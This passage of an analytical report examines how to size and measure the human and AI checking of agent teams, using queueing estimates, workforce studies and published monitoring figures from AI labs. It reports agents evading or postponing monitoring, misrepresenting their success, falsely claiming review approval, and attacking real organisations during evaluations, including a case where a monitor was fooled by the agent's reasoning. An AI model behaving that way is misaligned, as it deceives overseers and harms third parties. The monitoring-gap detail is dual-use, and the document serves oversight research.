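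A robot's ability to run alone also differs from a person's willingness to leave it alone, and *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate quantities. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed. A supervisor who trusts agents too little interrupts them early and can handle fewer, while one who trusts them too much can handle more only by missing their mistakes.

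The simple estimate also assumes that each flag arrives just as the person becomes free. By the earlier queueing formula, flags would pile up without limit for a person supervising 80 workers. The average wait would be 40 minutes with 64 workers and 10 minutes with 40.

Switching between agents takes time as well. If a reviewer needs 5 minutes to work out what an agent was trying to do before starting a 10-minute review, the estimate falls from about 80 workers to 54.

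However, irregular requests don't always reduce the number of agents worth running. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the maximum team size is always at least as high as the fan-out estimate. A plausible reason is that when requests are irregular, a person in charge of exactly that many robots is sometimes idle, so adding a few more robots still gets extra work done, even though each waits longer. The order in which the person handles requests also matters. In simulations of robots surveying an area, the robots covered ground much faster when a different rule replaced first-come, first-served. Reviewers handling flags would sensibly start with those that could point to the most serious faults.

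### What Anthropic's workforce study measured

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a study of its staff based on internal records, surveys and 17 interviews. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, by August the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees. In the company's research organisations, the ratio was 19 to one.

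These ratios may count workers and checkers together, so they are not checking ratios. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study assumed that each person worked 40 hours a week and added up the running time of agents and their subagents, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent that starts ten subagents for an hour therefore adds at least ten hours, including any time the subagents spend checking each other's work.

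The human hours include meetings and everything else employees do, so the published ratio doesn't measure how much agent work each hour of supervision covers. At six to one, an employee's agents run for 240 hours a week. Each hour of supervision covers 30 agent hours if the employee spends 8 hours a week supervising them, but only 8 if the employee spends 30.

In non-technical departments, reading everything the agents produced would take more than half of a working week, so an employee who set aside 5 hours a week would get through less than a quarter of it. "Meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Only part of that is checking, because meta-work also includes writing instructions and building tools to keep track of agents.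 The percentages are also shares of AI sessions, not of employees' time.

In interactive sessions, agents spent around 80% of the time waiting for a person. That fits the engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". But the waiting doesn't necessarily mean people are overworked, because leaving a session idle has little downside. An employee may start one, go to a meeting and come back later.

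Anthropic builds the models it uses, so its staff are not typical. A survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia found something similar on a smaller scale. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026), AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again. These figures are the workers' own estimates, and Glean, an AI company, sponsors the institute that ran the survey.

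### How one company's reviewers coped with more code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records instead of estimates to study a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI tools had a part in about 90% of pull requests.

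The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company also turned to AI reviewers. The last column below shows an estimate of how the number of pull requests in each row changed, based on the shares and the growth in volume. The estimate assumes that the starting shares describe early 2025.

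| Type of review | Share at start | Share at end | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI review | 19% | 84% | 14 times |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% | 3.1 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |

People therefore reviewed far more code than before, even though they reviewed a smaller share of it. The amount of careful attention from each person hardly changed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Some of these silent approvals may be reasonable, since an AI reviewer could already have raised the points a person would have made, but the records don't distinguish those from approvals that nobody thought about.

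The company's quality figures did not get worse. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures miss outages, unfixed defects, and code that is hard to maintain. AI checkers may have replaced human ones successfully, or damage may take longer to appear.

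Human review also remained slow. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion than the same author's other changes in the same month. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan their review capacity along with their output and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. This company was unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited access to the tools, so other companies may see a smaller increase in work.

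### How developers oversee agents in practice

The load calculation counts only the time people spend on flagged work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them every day, and found that oversight starts much earlier. Developers set limits before giving an agent its task, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. The calculation's ten minutes per flag does not include time for the first three.

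The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. That shortcut is sensible when the tests are thorough, but in a team with checking agents, the person may add nothing. If a checking agent has already run the tests, a person who looks only at the results repeats the same check and misses the same errors.

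Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 were volunteers with some experience of agents. The interviews show that some people who should know the tools well have these habits, but not how common the habits are.

### Whether approving agents' work makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves one request after another stops reading them closely. Over months, they also get less practice at the underlying work and so become less able to judge it. The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more an automatic system does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

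Good checkers can make this worse. In the numerical example, a reviewer who confirmed every flag without reading it would be right 64% of the time, and 84% of the time once the second checker has filtered the flags. As the checkers improve, the reviewer is more tempted to agree with them without thinking, and other people are less likely to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training rewards agents for writing that way, and careful review becomes even harder. They present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

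People might learn to review agents' requests as they learned to judge search results, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two tasks differ. A search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan, which is much harder to follow. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

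Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, from people who write with chatbots, and from developers' descriptions of their own work, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, a study that shares an author with the position paper. The evidence for fatigue seems stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. He and colleagues counted silent approvals, which are consistent with fatigue, but did not test whether the reviewers had become worse at finding faults.

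### Reserving people for consequential and disputed cases

One response is to show people fewer cases. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating expert attention as scarce, with clear limits on what an agent may do without approval and automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement. The designer could send a flag to a person only if the possible harm is large or the worker and checker still disagree after a second attempt. Other flags would go back to the workers.

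Suppose that 20% of the flags in the example involve serious harm and another 10% are disputed. People then see 2.25 flags an hour instead of 7.5. If each case still takes 10 minutes, the load falls from 1.25 reviewers to 0.38. But these are the difficult cases, and if they take 20 minutes each, the load is 0.75 reviewers.

Sending human reviewers only the difficult cases should reduce fatigue, but they may lose skill faster because they no longer see ordinary work and have less to compare those cases with. They also won't see mistakes that the worker and checker share. Checking only close votes had the same weakness in Krishnamaneni's model.

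Having people review a small random sample of approved work helps with both problems. Reviewing two approved outputs an hour, at 10 minutes each, raises the load from 0.75 to 1.08 reviewers. That is not far below the original 1.25, so the main benefit is better use of people's time rather than a smaller staff.

Reviewing only the sample would be dull, because only about 2.7% of the approved outputs are faulty and even a perfect reviewer would find one fault every 18 hours or so. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also giving reviewers seeded faults. If one in five sampled outputs contained a seeded fault, reviewers would see one every two and a half hours.

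They also suggest that people record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, regularly do some of the underlying work without AI, and rotate between tasks. This takes time that the load calculation leaves out, and people may dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that don't make them think harder. They drew most of these measures from research on other kinds of automation and have not tested them on people who supervise teams of agents.

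## Measuring whether checking keeps pace in a running system

The right number of checkers changes once a system is running, because designers add workers, replace models and give the team new kinds of task. Adding checkers helps if work is waiting to be checked, but not if the existing checkers are approving faulty work.

### Seven measures and their warning signs

Most of these measures come from earlier calculations, but three need definitions. The escalation rate is the share of checked outputs that a checker passes to a stronger checker or a person. The backlog is the number of outputs waiting for a check. The checking cost per accepted output is the cost of checks and rework divided by the number of accepted outputs.

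| Measure | Too few checkers | Weak checkers | Changed workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by risk class | Falls, usually in low-risk work first | Stays the same | Falls in the class that is growing |
| Delay before review | Waits grow, but checks take as long as before | Changes little | Checks themselves take longer |
| Escalation rate | Changes little | Rises or falls while the work stays the same | Changes with a new task or worker model |
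| Catch rate on seeded faults | Falls only if checkers rush | Falls | Falls on new kinds of fault |
| False alarm rate | Changes little | Rises in most classes | Rises in one class |
| Backlog | Grows day after day | Grows if false alarms cause much rework | Jumps when output jumps |
| Checking cost per accepted output | Changes little | Rises with rework, or falls if checkers approve everything | Rises as checks get longer |

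Delay is the earliest sign of too few checkers. In the numerical example, 100 workers with 30% coverage need about 14 checkers. The next table keeps 14 checkers while the number of workers grows, under the same queueing assumptions.

| Workers | Checking load | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 71% | 26 seconds |
| 120 | 12 | 86% | 2.4 minutes |
| 130 | 13 | 93% | 7.1 minutes |
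| 150 | 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With 130 workers, the wait is about 16 times as long as with 100, although coverage hasn't changed and the backlog is still stable. With 150, the backlog grows by 6 outputs an hour. The load can also rise without new workers. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the number of commits by Anthropic's engineers grew fivefold in six months. A team should therefore record outputs per worker and how long checks take, along with the seven measures.

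The delay should be measured from the worker's action to the moment when someone can respond to the verdict. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes de* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's monitoring in which METR and Redwood Research found that an agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by never returning control to the user. A delay measured from the end of the session would not have included this wait. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found, but as of late October its alerts to staff outside frontier training operated only during working hours. Even short delays can matter. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

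Coverage needs a separate figure for each class of risk, because an average can hide a class that nobody checks. If 10 of the 200 outputs an hour in the example change payment code, a team that checks 60 outputs has 30% coverage whether it checks all 10 payment changes or none of them. Anthropic had this kind of gap in its bioweapon filters, which screen conversations rather than agents' work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned the filters off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also turned off logging, so the conversations didn't reach any review system.

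Missing records can also make coverage look higher than it is. OpenAI said it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). METR and Redwood later found that about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The two figures may not cover the same period, but the gap is a good reason to count outputs from an independent source, such as billing records, rather than from the checkers' own logs.

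The escalation rate is the hardest measure to interpret because it falls both when workers make fewer faults and when checkers catch a smaller share of them. The 60 risk-ranked checks in the example produce 7.5 flags an hour. That number falls to 5.25 if the workers' fault rate halves, and to 5.1 if the catch rate halves instead. The share of flags that are right is also almost the same, at 46% and 47%. But 0.6 faults an hour get past the checkers in the first case, compared with 3.6 in the second.

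Seeded faults can separate the two explanations, because the catch rate on them falls only in the second case. The test needs enough faults to distinguish a real decline from chance. With 100 a week, a drop from 80% to 74% could easily be chance, and only a drop of about 11 points or more would suggest a real decline. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the workers' model, even if the checkers stay the same. Help Net Security describes how a monitor keeps judging a new model by rules written for the old one until someone updates them.

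Measuring false alarms requires a similar test on outputs known to be sound. People's verdicts on flags give a quicker estimate, but only if they read the flags carefully. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. If checkers raise more false alarms, the people who review their flags may become the bottleneck even though the checkers have no backlog.

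The cost per accepted output can fall because checkers approve work they should reject. In the example, 60 checks and the rework they cause cost $81 an hour, or about 41 cents per accepted output. If the checkers approved everything, there would be no rework and the cost would fall to 36 cents. The cost should also include storing the records that checkers read. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that this storage can become impractical if a company logs every step an agent takes.

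### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied three such measures to the company's own agents. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes them as coverage, or how much agent activity the company monitors; latency, or how long review takes; and the escalation rate, or how often monitors flag an agent's behaviour.

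In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an online monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 21,000. If those decisions all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent averaged about 45 an hour.

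A second monitor runs after the agents have acted. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

News reports differ on the unit of the offline flag rate. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives it as one to two "cases" per 1,000, right after the figure for blocked decisions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says one to two transcripts per 1,000. A transcript is the record of a run and can contain many decisions, so this rate can't be compared directly with the rate of one in 47,000.

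The two monitors may not cover the same work. At one to two flags per 1,000 transcripts, 100,000 flags a week imply 50 to 100 million transcripts. The online monitor covered only about 230 million decisions a week. If both monitors covered the same work, that would be two to five decisions per transcript, which is very few for agents that can work for hours. Probably either the offline monitor also reads traffic from other systems, or the company divides long runs into many short transcripts.

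The 100% coverage figure applies only to the online monitor on one platform in August. Diario TI reports that Anthropic's risk report, with data up to 15 July, describes some other traffic of which the company reviewed only a 0.2% sample. That traffic included seven security evaluation runs in which Claude attacked real companies. Even a perfect checker reading a 0.2% sample would have had about a 1.4% chance of seeing any of those runs.

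The latency figure, "usually within seconds", covers the automated check before an action, but not how long an escalated case waits for a person. The number of case summaries reaching people has risen from about 30 a week, in Help Net Security's June account, to about 50. To judge whether human review is keeping pace, an outsider would also need to know the weekly number of serious cases.

### Full coverage and a low block rate do not reveal the catch rate

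A monitor can examine everything and still miss most of the harm. If *q* is the share of decisions that are harmful, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then with full coverage

block rate = q × d + (1 − q) × f.

Anthropic published the left side of this equation, but many combinations of values on the right give the same result. The table shows three invented cases, each with a billion decisions and 21,000 blocks.

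| Harmful decisions | Harmful decisions blocked | False alarms | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| None | None | 21,000 | Not defined |

The block rate limits how often the monitor can raise false alarms. Unless harmful decisions are very common, the false alarm rate can't be much higher than one in 47,000, so the monitor rarely interrupts sound work even though it screens every action. The block rate doesn't measure how much harm the monitor misses.

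The offline flag rate has the same problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents also severely misrepresented their success in about 2%, and some falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. If 2% of Anthropic's transcripts contained such behaviour, a monitor that flagged 0.1% to 0.2% of them could catch at most a tenth of it. If only 0.01% did, the same flag rate could cover every case. Zhang's sessions came from other users and a different mix of tasks, so they don't show which figure is closer to Anthropic's actual rate.

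Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean programmers of Anthropic's post, says that to verify the oversight figures, outsiders would need published detection rates on known misbehaviour and independent attempts to defeat the monitors.

### Why the safety share of computing is not the checking share

Anthropic also estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of its computing for AI research and development went to safety, as did about 12% of the part that AI led. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes these percentages as computing for "safety monitoring", which makes them sound like a checking ratio.

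But the category covers safety research, such as alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation, according to Infobae. An experiment on how to train a more honest model counts as safety work but doesn't check anyone's output. An agent that reviews code for a new training system is a checker, but its computing might well count as capability work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that Anthropic put computing that advanced safety and capability equally into the capability category. The share that goes to checking could therefore be higher or lower than 6%.

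To calculate it, Anthropic would have to label each model call as worker or checker and include the monitors that run outside research projects. This might be a good figure for outsiders to request, since *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

### How Anthropic's first transcript review missed an incident

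Anthropic's investigation of its security evaluations shows why a team has to measure coverage and catch rate separately. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own evaluations for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In each incident, Claude was supposed to attack a simulated target, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems.

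A fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that the first review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, scanned it, and found the incident about seven months after it happened.

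By this account, the reviewer missed the incident because the January transcript was never in the set under review. An agent may still have been at fault, since an agentic search left the transcript out, but Anthropic doesn't explain why the search failed. A better reviewer of the 141,006 runs would not have found the incident, though checking the list of runs against an independent record of all evaluations might have.

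In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar rightly asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts only after it had found the fourth incident. The first tier of this wider scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total. In the second tier, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

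This makes another missed transcript less likely, but it is weak evidence about the catch rate. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, so they weren't a random test. Even if they had been, finding all four would still be compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%.

Anthropic did find a reviewer error in another test, when it ran its monitors on the first three incidents. New monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but offline monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation. The monitor accepted this explanation and concluded that no real harm was occurring. More coverage would not have helped, because the monitor had the transcript and misjudged it. A checker with network records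 as well as the model's reasoning might have done better.

### What outsiders could ask companies to publish

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. A company can have enough capacity to check its agents and still have a gap, for instance if it skips checks to save money.

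Six of the metrics bear directly on checking. The last column gives Chan and colleagues' assessment of how practical each one is.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate when a model is told to sabotage research | Catch rate | Low to moderate |
| Staff time spent on oversight | Human checking capacity | Among the easiest oversight metrics |
| Defect rate at each level of oversight | Faults that get past checkers | Requires the most effort |
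| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Need for checking | Requires somewhat more effort |
| Computing used for each activity | Cost of checking, if it has its own category | Relatively straightforward |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Gaps in coverage | Among the easiest oversight metrics |

Anthropic's September figures are mostly about coverage and computing, which are among the easier things to measure. The sabotage test would add more because it measures detection, but it needs a closed copy of the company's research environment and models instructed to misbehave. Chan and colleagues warn that such staged attempts may be unrealistic, and that companies might selectively publish good results.

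The defect rate comes closest to what a designer wants to know, but it is easy to misread. In the example with risk-ranked checks, the checked outputs are the riskiest. 10% of them are faulty before checking, and 2.3% of those that pass are still faulty. Because 2.9% of the unchecked outputs are faulty, comparing only the 2.3% and 2.9% rates makes checking seem to make almost no difference. A fair comparison requires the team to leave some outputs unchecked at random and compare them with checked outputs of similar risk.

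A better monitor finds more subversion attempts, so a rising count may mean a company has worse agents or better checkers. The count should therefore appear next to a detection rate.

Companies may not want to publish all of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of subversion incidents and of how computing is distributed, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Another option is to let outside evaluators test the claims from inside the company. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims for evaluators to test, including separate claims about coverage, the ability to detect a rogue agent, and the trustworthiness of the monitors.

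Anthropic says it plans to host such evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Earlier reviewers had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, so they couldn't test whether the monitors work. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

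### A procedure for changing the ratio

If the measures suggest that the ratio is wrong, the designer can test a new one on part of the work:

1. Choose one factor to change, such as coverage, the number of checkers per output or the length of a check. Keep the models and instructions the same.
2. Assign incoming tasks at random to the old arrangement or the new one, and run both at the same time. A comparison of this month with last month could confuse the effect of the checkers with a change in the work.
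3. Give both arrangements the same total budget, including rework and human review, as in the equal-budget test for deciding whether to have checkers at all.
4. Audit a random sample of accepted outputs from each, including unchecked ones, with a slower and more reliable check. The auditor shouldn't know which arrangement produced an output.
5. Compare the undetected faults and the amount of completed work.

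Suppose the team in the example has $312 an hour to spend and considers raising the number of checks from 60 to 100. Each check costs as much as one output, so the extra 40 checks mean 40 fewer outputs. The table leaves out rework and uses the same risk ranking as before.

| Per hour | 60 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 80 |
| Busy checkers per worker | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Completed outputs | 200 | 160 |
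| Faults caught | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Undetected faults | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Outputs with an undetected fault | 2.6% | 1.9% |

The new arrangement catches hardly any more faults. Much of the fall in undetected faults comes from producing less work, so the team needs both the number and the percentage of undetected faults. The new arrangement produces about 18 fewer outputs for each undetected fault it avoids, which could be worthwhile for payment software but not for drafts.

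Small differences take a lot of auditing to confirm. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2.6% fault rate from a 1.9% rate at the 95% confidence level, the team would have to audit about 6,200 outputs from each arrangement. Distinguishing the 5% rate without checking from the 1.1% rate with full checking takes only about 300 from each. A team should therefore test large changes first, and smaller ones only if the difference would be worth the auditing. It should repeat the test after a large increase in the workforce or a change of model, since either can alter the fault rate and the time a check takes.
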